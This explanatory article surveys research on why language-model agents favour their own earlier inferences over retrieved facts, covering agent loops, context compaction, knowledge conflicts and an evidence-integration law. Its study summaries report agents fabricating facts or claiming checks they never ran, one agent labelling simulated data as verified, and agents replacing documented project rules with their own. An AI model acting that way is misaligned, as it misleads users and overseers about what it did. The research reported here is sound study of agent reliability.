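# Why language-model agents prefer their own inferences to facts they have retrieved

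## The two kinds of text in an agent's context

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It writes reasoning, calls a tool such as a search engine, reads the result, and repeats this until it writes an answer. People use agents for research, programming and other work that takes many steps. By the time an agent answers, its context contains two kinds of text. Some of it came from outside, as search results, opened pages or files. The model wrote the rest, which mixes conclusions drawn from the evidence with guesses. Sometimes an agent retrieves a correct fact and still has it in its context, but gives an answer that follows one of its own guesses.

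In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, Diehl and Lim (2026) recorded two agents that found the facts needed to answer a question but still answered it wrongly. Both agents ran the model GPT-4.1 Mini. The question, "Who is Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham's aunt?", comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a collection of test questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph. Both agents opened paragraphs that identify Eleanor de Bohun as Humphrey's mother and Mary de Bohun as Eleanor's sister, so the answer was Mary. One agent answered Lady Anne Neville, who was not related to Humphrey according to Diehl and Lim, and the other answered Eleanor. *Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham (+1399)*, an authority record from IRHT, a French institute for the history of texts, also lists Eleanor as his parent, alongside Thomas of Woodstock.

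### The agent loop

In the simplest arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation, software runs a search on the user's question and pastes the passages it finds into the text the model reads. In a research agent, the model writes the queries itself, over many rounds. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the procedure for Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness, the software around the model, first assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. If the model responds by requesting a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user without requesting another tool.

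Codex appends the model's reasoning and tool request to the prompt, along with the tool's output. The old prompt stays unchanged at the start of the new one. Each request to OpenAI's servers contains the whole history, because Codex does not rely on the servers to store the previous request. The prompt is therefore the model's only record of what has happened in the task.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, put the same loop formally. A run, or trajectory, is a series of triplets (r, a, o): the reasoning, the tool calls, and the observations that the tools return. The harness turns all the triplets so far into one stretch of text, the context C, and the model produces the next reasoning and the next action from it:

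(rₜ, aₜ) ~ π(· | Cₜ₋₁)

Here π is the model's probability distribution over possible outputs, and t counts the turns. The formula has a single input, which contains both retrieved pages and the model's own earlier text.

In two measurements, retrieved text took up far more of an agent's context than the model's own text. Zhang and colleagues measured contexts at the end of search runs and found that observations made up more than 85% of the tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. In *Context engineering*, Isabella He (2026) ran an Anthropic model on eight long review documents about aging in laboratory animals and yeast. File contents made up 96.3% of the 335,279 tokens in the final context, the model's reasoning made up 1.7%, and records of its tool calls, including two long notes the model wrote, made up 1.9%. So when an agent's answer follows its own text, the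 amount of that text is unlikely to be the reason.

### Why the model's sentences become its input

A language model produces text one token at a time. From the text so far it computes a probability for every possible next token, the software selects one, and that token joins the text before the next computation. For a passage of n tokens written after a context C, the probability is a product:

P(w₁ | C) × P(w₂ | C, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | C, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

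The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, whoever wrote them. Suppose the model writes, in its reasoning, that Eleanor de Bohun is Humphrey's aunt. From the next token onward, that sentence is input, just like the paragraph that identifies Eleanor as his mother. The sentence can shift the probabilities of later words whether or not it is true. If the model later writes a correction, the mistake stays in the context unless the harness removes it.

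This is usually useful. A model can work out who the mother is in one step and look for her sister in the next, because the intermediate result is there to read. But the model carries a wrong intermediate result forward in the same way. Codex labels the items in its context by type, so tool output can be distinguished from reasoning. However, none of the labels Bolin shows marks whether a sentence of reasoning is based on a retrieved page or unsupported.

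### Summaries, cleared results and notes

A model has a limit on the total number of input and output tokens in one call, and a long task can exceed it. The harness then has to shorten the context, and the common ways of doing so change the proportions of retrieved and self-written text.

Compaction replaces the transcript with a summary. Anthropic's version, as Isabella He describes it, starts by default at 150,000 tokens and summarizes everything, including user messages, reasoning, tool results and earlier summaries. Facts that were in a source's own words are then either restated in the model's words or lost. Early versions of Codex also used a written summary, but the current one returns an encrypted item, so a developer cannot read what was kept.

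Tool-result clearing is narrower. The harness replaces old tool outputs with a placeholder and keeps the model's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues call this observation masking, and in their experiments the harness kept the five most recent observations and all of the reasoning. On the Humphrey question, such a harness could delete the paragraph about Eleanor but keep a remark that she "seems to be the aunt". Zhang and colleagues' harness also stores every opened page outside the context in a "page pool", so the agent can reopen a page without a new search.

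In this field, "memory" usually means notes that the model writes to storage outside the context and reads back later, perhaps in another session. The model reads them by calling a tool, so its own words come back as a tool result and look much like a document.

In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of agents on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn against confusing three properties. The number of steps a task needs is a property of the task, the number of tokens a model can attend to at once is a property of the model, and whether information persists between steps or sessions is a property of the system. A system can have an enormous context window and still start every session with nothing from earlier ones. The Humphrey question needed only two short paragraphs out of ten, so an agent can prefer its own inference to a retrieved fact even on a task that is neither long nor especially demanding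 of memory.

### Three sources that can disagree

Researchers who study knowledge conflicts in language models have mostly worked with two sources of knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the usual division between parametric knowledge, which is stored in the model's weights after training, and contextual knowledge, which arrives when the model runs, through user instructions, retrieved documents and tool outputs. A widely used 2024 classification by Xu and colleagues, summarized in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), distinguishes conflicts between context and training knowledge, conflicts between retrieved passages, and inconsistencies within training knowledge. Neither scheme has a separate category for what the model itself wrote a few steps earlier.

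*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (Li, Shi and Li, 2026) treats the reasoning trace, the text a model writes for itself before it answers, as a third source. On the Humphrey question, the sources would be whatever GPT-4.1 Mini retained from training about the English nobility, the paragraphs it opened, and the conclusions it wrote along the way. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between conflicts that arise during an agent's run. Tool results may conflict with the model's prior beliefs, or the model's own outputs may introduce claims that contradict other information in the trajectory.

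A conflict between a model's written inference and a retrieved passage differs from a conflict between two retrieved documents, even though all of them are text in the context. Either document may contain information the other lacks, but an inference contains only what the model took from the documents or from its training. If the model has written that Eleanor is the aunt, and a paragraph identifies her as the mother, the model's sentence is not a second independent source. The inference could still be right, since pages contain errors and a model can sometimes work that out, but its support then comes from the reasons behind it, not from its presence in the context.

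Experiments can also separate the sources. Sun and colleagues first asked a model the question without any documents to find out what it had learned in training. Li and colleagues separated the trace from the evidence by having a model reason from an edited passage, such as one that changed the television host Jimmy Fallon's birthplace, and then supplying the original passage when the model had to answer. An answer is *evidence-following* if it matches the current passage and *trace-following* if it matches the earlier reasoning.

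### What counts as the failure

An agent has preferred its own inference to a retrieved fact when all of the following hold:

1. A tool returned the correct fact during the task.
2. The fact was still available when the model produced its answer, either in the context or in notes that the harness put in front of it.
3. The answer contradicts the fact and follows a statement the model had written itself, and nothing retrieved since then supports that statement.

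Several other failures produce the same wrong answer. An agent that never opened the paragraph about Eleanor had a search failure. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fact can be true in an agent's environment without the agent having observed it, and requires that evidence be about the specific thing in question. Reading that one credit-card charge was for $49.99 does not establish the amount of a second charge, even if the two match. Similarly, an agent that read a page about a different Humphrey would not have retrieved the identity of the Earl's mother.

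Evidence can also drop out of the context after the agent has found it. In one of the test sets that Li and colleagues used, truncation at 12,000 characters removed at least one necessary paragraph from 171 of 2,000 questions, so the model could not use it. Evidence is also missing from the context when its page is kept only in a page pool and the agent does not reopen it.

Following an outdated source is also different from preferring an inference to a retrieved fact. An agent that copies an old, mistaken family tree has followed its evidence, but the evidence was wrong. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) accordingly lists outdated documents under conflicts between pieces of context. A model that invents an aunt when it has no documents isn't overriding a retrieved fact either, because it has none to override.

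An agent's preference for its own inferences is hardest to distinguish from an ordinary reasoning error. *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026) sorts failures by what happened to the evidence. It may be "ignored", or "contested and lost" when another claim overrides it. In "wrong reasoning", the evidence was available and unopposed, but the conclusion was still wrong. For a single agent, it helps to check when the false conclusion first appeared. If it first appears in the answer, the model reasoned badly. If the model wrote it down earlier and the answer repeats it against the evidence, the case meets the definition.

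An agent can mention a fact without following it. *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark of geographic tasks, distinguishes having information from using it to constrain a decision, and describes agents that repeat a relevant fact and then commit to an answer incompatible with it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), agents acted on contradicting evidence in only 7 of the 68 failed runs that contained it. Lin and colleagues note that a trajectory records what information was available and what the agent did, but does not establish what the model internally relied on. An answer that agrees with an earlier guess may therefore have had another cause.

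### The Humphrey runs in detail

The agent that gave the answer "Lady Anne Neville" used a method called Agentic SSR, which checks every action before carrying it out. One model call proposes an action. A second splits the reasoning behind it into established facts, the justification they give, and the action itself. Three verifier calls then judge each part. The agent's first two reads supplied both relationships it needed, but it kept reading, first about the father's relatives, which was reasonable because a father's sister is also an aunt, and then about unrelated branches of the family. On the last turn, all three verifiers rejected its statement of the facts. Overturning the statement also required most of them to agree on a correction, and they did not, so it stood and the agent submitted its answer. The run took 66 model calls, exactly the number six turns take at eleven calls each,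 so the agent never revised a step.

The other agent used Reflexion, a method that repeats a failed attempt and carries written feedback into the next one. In each of its five attempts, the agent read both relationships and then named Eleanor, the mother, as the aunt. The feedback between attempts was to verify the family relationships further, although the paragraphs had already stated them.

Both agents clearly retrieved the facts, but the decisive pages may have left the context before Agentic SSR answered. Diehl and Lim list the text returned by the previous action as part of each prompt, but no earlier paragraphs. The Reflexion result could also be explained by the same model making the same mistake five times. The evidence was sufficient to answer the question. In a separate run recorded for illustration, an agent again proposed a wrong answer while retrieving, but a new call given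 only the question and the source text answered Mary de Bohun.

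## How often agents fail with the right evidence in hand

An agent may give a wrong final answer because it lacked the evidence or because it had the evidence and failed to use it, and someone has to read the whole trajectory to find out which. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, researchers at Villanova University had Anthropic's model Claude read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents share one task. In 68 of the runs (72%), a tool result or a message contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent ever mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued unchanged. For example, an agent assigned to verify results noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified.

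Most of the runs come from Who&When, a public collection of failures on research questions. Of these, 29 used Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs agents that browse, read files and write code, and 59 used CaptainAgent, where a manager assembles a team of experts. The other 7 runs come from a second collection. For each run, Claude looked for the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure, and then for any evidence against it.

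The faults in the Who&When runs began early, at a median of 18% of the way through. Of the 95 failures, 40 started with a wrong decision made with adequate information, 25 with a fabrication (an agent made up a fact or claimed a lookup or check it had never done), and only 10 with an observation that an agent misread or dropped. In 32 of the 68 runs with contradicting evidence, that evidence was already there when the fault occurred.

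Noticing a problem rarely helped. In 29 runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, and in 34 runs, agents responded to one, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the false information. The new plan typically changed the next action but not the belief behind it, and the agents went back into the same loop.

The 72% is a share of failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often agents ignore evidence. An agent that notices a contradiction and corrects itself will often succeed, and the sample excludes successful runs. The labels also come from a language model, and the researchers have no figures for agreement between human annotators. The best outside check compared where Claude placed the start of the error with the step that human annotators had marked as decisive, and the two were within one step of each other in 52 of 88 runs. In 55% of the Magentic-One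 runs, a content filter stopped the orchestrator and the harness then printed an answer that no agent had written, so that answer can't have followed an agent's guess. Both collections appeared in 2025, and their agent systems are well behind current ones.

### Rates that include successful runs

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, counted every run, successful or not. They gave six open-weight models the same search tools and 830 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark with a fixed library of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators labeled which documents are sufficient to derive each answer. The researchers called a failed run a retrieval gap if the agent had never found such a document, and a utilization gap if it had found at least one.

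Retrieval gaps made up 51.6% to 64.1% of errors for five of the six models. For the sixth, Kimi K2.6, 52.0% of errors were utilization gaps. Kimi answered 69.2% of the questions correctly, so it failed with a relevant document in hand on about 16% of all questions. That figure probably overstates how often Kimi failed with the needed fact in its context. Finding a single relevant document was enough to count, although the questions have 2.9 on average. The search tool also showed at most 512 tokens of each document, and the agents opened few documents in full, so an agent could find a document without reading the sentence it needed. The figure also includes runs that ended without an answer.

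The rate is lower in a version of the memory test LongMemEval that gives the model every passage it needs. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions on this version. Judge models from two families agreed that 16 of these failures were "state drift", in which the current fact is in the context but the model acts on an outdated or incomplete version of it. Those 16 were 44% of the failures and 5% of all the questions.

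On MemoryArena, a benchmark in which agents use their memory to complete tasks, the judges attributed 63.5% of shopping failures, 38.5% of search failures and 19.0% of travel-planning failures to state drift. Fan and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits because human annotators assigned the label less often than the judge model did. Extra reasoning didn't improve DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on 50 LongMemEval questions. It scored 84% without a reasoning trace and 76% with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

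In state drift, the wrong value may be one the agent was given rather than one it inferred. If a user first says that a project has 1,600 annotators and later changes this to 1,200, an agent that still uses 1,600 is relying on an outdated fact. The judges usually agreed on whether a failure was drift, but their agreement on why the agent used the wrong value was close to zero. They could not tell, for instance, whether the model had failed to apply an update or had followed a more prominent competing value.

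Some newer models also continue after seeing a reason to stop. *AgentAbstain* (2026) covers 1,637 runs in which the reason (a failed tool, conflicting evidence or a new risk) appeared only in a tool result. Agents handled 62.6% of these runs correctly. In 27.6%, they saw the problem and continued, and in the rest they never saw it or acted before it appeared. The GPT-5 family, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the relevant tool result in nearly every run, so when they failed, they had usually continued despite it. However, the test measures whether an agent stops, and an agent might believe a warning but still judge that it can continue.

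### Unused evidence is often harmless

Agents also leave a lot of evidence unused when they succeed. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) analyzed agents on scientific tasks, from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labeled what each step of a trajectory did. In 68% of trajectories, an agent gathered a result and then continued without using it. Agents revised a belief after evidence refuted it in only 26% of trajectories.

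The rate of unused results was highest, at 82%, in tasks that mostly require carrying out a known procedure, and was 60% in tasks that require forming and testing hypotheses. But the agents generally did better on the procedural tasks. The 68% figure is not a failure rate, because a result that only confirms that a step worked may not need further use.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced what four open-weight models did after a search returned evidence for the correct answer. The evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time. GLM-5.1 had the lowest rate, yet it was the most accurate of the six models that Liu and colleagues tested on the same benchmark, at 74.1%. The two studies used different harnesses, but a low rate of visible use doesn't have to mean a low score. Some of the unused results may have repeated what the agent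 had already found.

### Errors in search and research agents

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to classify agents' errors. The paper distinguished deep-search agents, which look for a specific fact, from deep-research agents, which write long reports from many sources. For deep search, it defined "observation neglect" as retrieving relevant information but failing to use it in later reasoning.

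Across four benchmarks, the judge found observation neglect in 50 of 403 tasks for MiroThinker-30B, an open-weight search model, and in 6 for GPT-5-mini. The lower count doesn't show that GPT-5-mini handles evidence better, because an agent that stops early has less evidence to neglect. Stopping too early was GPT-5-mini's most common error, which the judge found in 174 tasks. MiroThinker searched for longer. On XBench-DS, one of the four benchmarks, neglect accounted for 18 of MiroThinker's 28 faulty runs.

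Yu and colleagues found that 80 of 100 research reports from Step Deep Research, which ran on Step-3.5-Flash, and 25 of 100 from Open Deep Research, which ran on GPT-5, made claims that the retrieved sources did not support. They define this error as the agent filling a gap when evidence is missing or incomplete, which is different from overriding a retrieved fact. A separate category, for neglected contradictions and overreliance on some sources, affected 23 and 10 reports respectively, but it concerns conflicts between sources.

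In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) also checked the steps before the report. They broke each trajectory into single claims and planned actions, and compared the claims with the retrieved documents. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, sorts failures into the four types in the table, a scheme they call PING after the initials. They tested research products from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and xAI, and an open-source system from Salesforce. The figures for intent and propagation exclude xAI's Grok because its website does not show its plans.

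| Type of failure | What the researchers measured | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Planned actions that build on an earlier hallucination | 0.2–1.8% of actions |
| Intent | Planned actions that depart from the request | 0.4–3.9% of actions |
| Intent | Parts of the request that the agent never addresses | 4.2–28.5% of parts |
| Noise-induced | Neglect of relevant retrieved passages | score of 0.10–0.48 |
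| Grounding | Claims that no retrieved evidence supports | 9.8–15.1% of claims |
| Grounding | Claims that cite the wrong retrieved source | 7.5–21.4% of claims |

The noise-induced score is the one that measures unused evidence. The software groups similar passages into clusters and ranks the clusters by relevance to the question. Each cluster c that the agent ignores adds a penalty:

P_c = (S_c × N_c) / R_c

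Here S_c is the size of the cluster, R_c is its rank, with 1 the most relevant, and N_c is the number of lower-ranked clusters that the agent used. Suppose an agent ignores the second-ranked cluster, which contains six passages, but uses three lower-ranked clusters. The penalty is 6 × 3 / 2 = 9. The score is the total penalty divided by the worst possible total, so it falls between 0 and 1. A score of 0.48 therefore doesn't mean the agent ignored 48% of the facts.

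The propagation rate is the closest measure of how often an agent's own false claims influence its research, and it is low. But it covers only planned actions, and a false claim can also go straight into the answer without prompting another search. Zhan and colleagues traced agents' errors on short-answer questions and found that, for most of the agents, a fabricated claim in an intermediate summary often preceded the wrong answer.

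They also report an "anchor effect", in which agents used far fewer passages from the later stages of their research than from the early ones, even when the later documents were more relevant. The researchers suggest that agents may settle on an answer early and stop taking in new evidence, but the later documents may also add little that is new. The rates come from a deliberately hard set of 100 questions. The researchers selected 75 because two other agents had hallucinated most on them, and altered the other 25 so that they had no answer.

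### Whether reasoning steps rest on the evidence

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SeekBench, which checks individual reasoning steps against the evidence the agent has retrieved. Three experts annotated 190 trajectories to develop the labels. GPT-4.1-mini then applied the labels to 28,493 trajectories from agents built on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024.

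The best agent scored 0.27, meaning that the retrieved evidence supported about 27% of the reasoning steps in an average trajectory. This agent was the ordinary model with a few worked examples in its prompt. Versions trained for search with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, all scored lower, although they timed their answers better.

Scores varied widely with the type of step. Search-R1, one of the trained agents, scored 0.63 when summarizing what it had found, but every agent scored below 0.2 when forming plans. The low planning scores are partly expected, because a plan has to go beyond what the agent already knows.

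The trained agents' answers show failure more directly. When the labeling model considered the evidence clear and sufficient, 31.6% of their answers were correct, compared with 8.4% when they had no supporting evidence. More than two thirds of the answers given with good evidence were therefore still wrong. Shao and colleagues did not test whether those wrong answers repeated an unsupported statement from an earlier step. A small model may also draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence.

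### Agents that answer from their own output files

In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions to answer with PHREEQC, a geochemistry simulator. The researchers could check exactly what each agent had computed, read and answered. PHREEQC writes an official report after each run, and an agent can also request a second file that shows quantities it chooses with more digits. In one condition, the harness pasted the report into the context. In another, it supplied only a table of contents, and the agent had to open the sections it wanted.

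When given the table of contents, the GPT models often did not open the report and answered from the file they had defined themselves. Zhang and colleagues call this evidence substitution. For a question about the acidity of a solution after a reaction, the report gave a pH of 2.751, which was the correct option. GPT-5.1 read only its own file, which gave 2.75065. It dropped the last two digits and chose 2.750.

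The table shows how often each model skipped the report. The last column covers cases where rounding the number the agent saw gives the correct option, but truncating it gives a wrong one.

| Model | Left the report unopened | Chose the cut-off number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 53.0% | 19 of 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 26 of 35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.8% | 15 of 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.5% | 1 of 35 |

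Accuracy was lower with the table of contents than with the pasted report, by 11.3 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 points for GPT-5.2, although the second difference was not statistically significant. To rule out differences in the simulations as the cause, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation on 131 questions and continued from the same point with each form of delivery. Accuracy was 71.2% with the pasted report and 61.8% with the table of contents, a clear loss of 9.4 points.

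Telling the models to round correctly did not help. GPT-5.2 still chose the cut-off number in 17 of 25 cases, which suggests that poor rounding was not the cause. Telling the agents to answer from the official report worked much better. They then almost always opened it, and when they saw the correct value they answered correctly about 99% of the time. The table of contents had not lowered GPT-5.4's overall accuracy, but this instruction raised it by about eight points, so the model had a problem that its final score did not show.

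In these cases the agent preferred a file it had made itself, but that file wasn't a guess. The simulator calculated the numbers in both files, and the agent only chose which quantities to print. The report was also never in the context, so these cases don't meet the definition of preferring an inference to a retrieved fact. The loss of accuracy depends partly on the task, because the answer options often differed only in the last digit. The GPT models ran without a reasoning-effort setting, and more deliberate reasoning might change the result.

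### When the agent's own statement replaces the evidence

Most of these studies show that the agent had evidence available and did not use it well. To show that an inference displaced the evidence, researchers also have to find the agent's earlier statement and establish that the answer follows it, and few have counted such cases.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) provides the most direct count. In an audit of 100 failed attempts by agents using twelve models, 25 agents replaced a rule in the project's documentation with one they had written themselves, then defended it over several submissions. In another 21 cases, a test the agent ran reported the violation, but the agent did not fix it in any of its four submissions. These 21 cases show that agents left evidence unused, but not what they relied on instead. Because this sample, too, contains only failures, 25% is not the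 rate at which agents invent rules.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) tested embodied agents, which act in physical or simulated surroundings. It measured what an agent believed before an action, after the action but before its result, and after the result. At first the agent had no strong belief. After acting but before observing the result, it formed a strong but incorrect belief based on its own expectation. The contrary result then shifted that belief slightly toward the truth, but not enough to reverse it.

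Changing the evidence is another way to test whether an answer depends on it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reversed the data behind the correct answers to scientific questions. Agents followed the new data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. The original answer may have come from training rather than from anything the agent wrote during the task. Experiments can separate these explanations by supplying both a written conclusion and evidence that conflicts with it.

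The studies mostly cover search, research and scientific agents, with models ranging from Qwen-2.5-7B to GPT-5.5. Their rates cannot be averaged because they have different denominators. The 5% and 16% figures are closer than the 72% figure to how often a user would see a failure, but each comes from one model on one benchmark, and neither is limited to cases in which the agent followed its own inference.

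## How much weight a retrieved fact gets, and how much it should get

A language model usually favors some answer before it reads any evidence. When a retrieved fact supports a different answer, the model's final answer depends on how strongly it favored the first one and how far the fact shifts it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured both in twelve open-weight models, over more than ten million trials. The models discounted what they already believed and readily accepted outside values, even ones they could identify as wrong. This makes it harder to explain why an agent would override a retrieved fact.

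### The evidence-integration law

Kawada and Kellis give the example of a model that has to calculate 4 × 28 + 15. The correct answer is 127, but a calculator reports 137. Before the model sees the report, it assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the report changes those probabilities. The evidence-integration law describes the change for any pair of answers:

log [p(v) / p(y)] = (1 + a) × log [q(v) / q(y)] + φ

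- v is the answer that the outside source proposes, here 137, and y is an answer to compare it with, here 127.
- q is the model's probability for an answer before it sees the evidence, and p is its probability afterwards.
- 1 + a is the prior weight, the share of its original preference that the model keeps. At 1 it keeps all of it, and at 0 it discards it.
- φ is the evidence tilt, which is how far the evidence moves the model toward v and away from y.

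The logarithms are natural, and they let us add where we would otherwise multiply odds. The logarithm is 0 for even odds, about 3 for odds of 20 to 1, and about −3 for odds of 1 to 20.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities when evidence arrives, corresponds to a = 0. The prior counts once, in full, and everything about the source goes into the tilt:

φ = log [r / (1 − r)] − log ν

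Here r is the source's reliability, the probability that it proposes a correct answer, and ν is the probability that a wrong report would be exactly v if the true answer were y. Suppose a source is right 90% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. Its report multiplies the odds by 9 × 10 = 90, a tilt of about 4.5, which is enough to overturn a prior of 20 to 1 in favor of the model's own answer. If the source always makes the same mistake, a report of that value multiplies the odds by only 9, and the model should keep its own answer. So even an ideal reasoner needs to know which errors a source makes as well as how often it makes them.

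### A worked example

Suppose only two answers are possible. The model's odds are 20 to 1 for its own guess over the retrieved value, and the evidence tilt is 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The table shows the result for two prior weights.

| Prior weight | From the prior | From the evidence | Final log-odds | Probability of the retrieved value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −1.0 | 27% |
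| 0.4 | −1.2 | +2.0 | +0.8 | 69% |

Lowering the weight on the model's initial probabilities from 1 to 0.4 makes it switch from its guess to the retrieved value, although the evidence is no stronger. Bayes' rule uses those probabilities without adjustment, so if they are overconfident, a lower weight could make the model's answers more accurate.

### What the measurements show

To measure the prior weight, Kawada and Kellis recorded the probability that a model gave each candidate answer without any evidence. They then showed it one candidate, either as a tool result or in a user's message, and recorded the probabilities again. The prior weight was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models they tested this way on arithmetic. It was lower when the candidate came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than from a user (0.30 to 0.85).

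On problems that a model solved only some of the time, a proposed value received a tilt of 7 to 36, much larger than the 2 in the example. With a prior weight of 0.4, a model would have to favor its own answer by about 40 million to one to keep it against a tilt of 7. The real margin is smaller because the correct answer and other nearby values also received some of the tilt.

The prior still mattered, since models were especially likely to accept a wrong value that matched their own usual mistake. Gemma-4-31B accepted its most common wrong answer 65% of the time when a source proposed it, but accepted other, similar wrong answers only 6% of the time. A faulty tool is therefore most likely to mislead a model when the two make the same mistakes.

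These results count against the simplest explanation for why models overrule evidence, which is that they rely too heavily on their training to accept a correction. But an agent's situation differs from these trials in ways that could matter. In the trials, the source proposed an answer to the exact question. When Kawada and Kellis kept the same number in the text but attributed it to an unrelated problem, a Llama model's acceptance rate fell from 86% to 33%. The paragraphs about Humphrey's family also don't give the answer directly. The agent has to combine two stated relationships to identify an aunt.

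The models in the trials also hadn't written down their first answer, which existed only as a set of probabilities, whereas an agent's guess is often a sentence in its context. If the agent treats that sentence as evidence too, the sentence shifts its answer toward the guess, which could offset the shift toward the retrieved fact. The trials used short prompts, and what a model learned in training may have more influence as the context gets longer.

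### Rejecting an answer and then using it

A model can recognize that a proposed answer is wrong and still give it. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles that ask for a set of true and false values satisfying a list of conditions. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check, because checking only requires going through the conditions. When the models were asked only to check solutions and had room to write out their working, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90% of the wrong ones. The twelfth, Llama-3.1-8B, rejected 73%.

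The researchers then presented the same wrong solutions to the models as suggestions from a tool or a user, and asked the models to solve the puzzles. The models adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had previously rejected, with the 100% rate including Qwen3-32B, which had rejected every wrong solution.

All the solutions in the checking test were wrong, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. A separate test included both satisfied and violated individual conditions, and eleven models averaged 67% to 100% across the two kinds. Most of them could tell the two apart, though some not very reliably.

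A model may also fail to run the check when its task is to answer. On physics and biology problems, the models had up to 4,096 tokens for working, but ten of the twelve typically used 33 or fewer. Gemma-4-31B used more. It adopted 45% of wrong answers in the third of its runs with the shortest working and 21% in the third with the longest, so in that model at least, some of the problem was too little checking.

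In other cases the model had the relevant information and didn't use it. Some arithmetic errors can be caught by checking the last digit. For example, 4 × 28 + 15 must end in 7, so 138 can't be right. The calculator's 137 passes this check, so only redoing the sum shows that it is wrong. Kawada and Kellis could read from the internal activations of both Gemma-4-E4B and Llama-3.1-8B whether a proposed value had the right last digit. Strengthening that signal raised Gemma's acceptance of proposed values from 37% to 53% but changed almost nothing in Llama, where the signal was at least as easy to read.

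So an agent may correctly note a contradiction in its reasoning and still answer as if it had not. Similarly, in the failed runs from Villanova University, agents acknowledged contrary evidence and continued unchanged. Those agents kept their own errors, whereas the models in these experiments adopted someone else's.

### Documents against training knowledge

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) had already found the same readiness to accept outside values. It gave six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug dosages, Olympic records and recent news, first without a document and then with one that contained either the correct answer or an altered one. Altered numbers ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. Altered names ranged from a small change, such as Bob Green to Rob Greene, to an absurd one, such as Blob Lawnface.

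When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, the model followed the document 61% of the time. Claude Opus, the most accurate of the six models, did so 31% of the time. The six models made the opposite mistake much less often, keeping their own wrong answer in 4% to 7% of cases where the document was right.

Wu and colleagues also found that models followed a document less often when its claim was less plausible, or when they had given their own answer a higher probability. Each 10-point rise in that probability lowered the rate of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. This fits the law, in which evidence acts on an existing preference. The models tested are now old, and the benchmark by design contains far more false documents than a normal search would return.

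Newer models also tend to follow a document that contradicts what they know. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions about health, economics and psychology. They kept only questions that every model could usually answer correctly on its own, then supplied a document arguing for a wrong answer. The models followed the document in most cases, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 resisted more than the others. The models resisted most on an older benchmark, FaithEval, where the false claims are easier to spot.

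Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer, but this doesn't prove that mentioning it helped. Gemini and the two open-weight models often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their explanation to the user.

*Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Or, 2026) reports more resistance to documents. GPT-4o-mini kept its original answer in 47% of conflicts and Qwen2.5-72B in 43%, compared with 33% to 35% for two smaller Qwen models. These figures may overstate how often the models gave the original answer, because they count any answer with an average token probability above 5%. The models also had to answer in at most five tokens, without reasoning. Still, the difference between models suggests that larger ones can be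 harder to correct.

### When a search tool reports that it found nothing

Search tools normally return their best matches even when none of them contains the answer. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what agents do when the tool reports a failed search instead. For 557 questions, they removed the answer passages from a Wikipedia search index. The tool then returned a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. The tool's description did not mention that this could happen.

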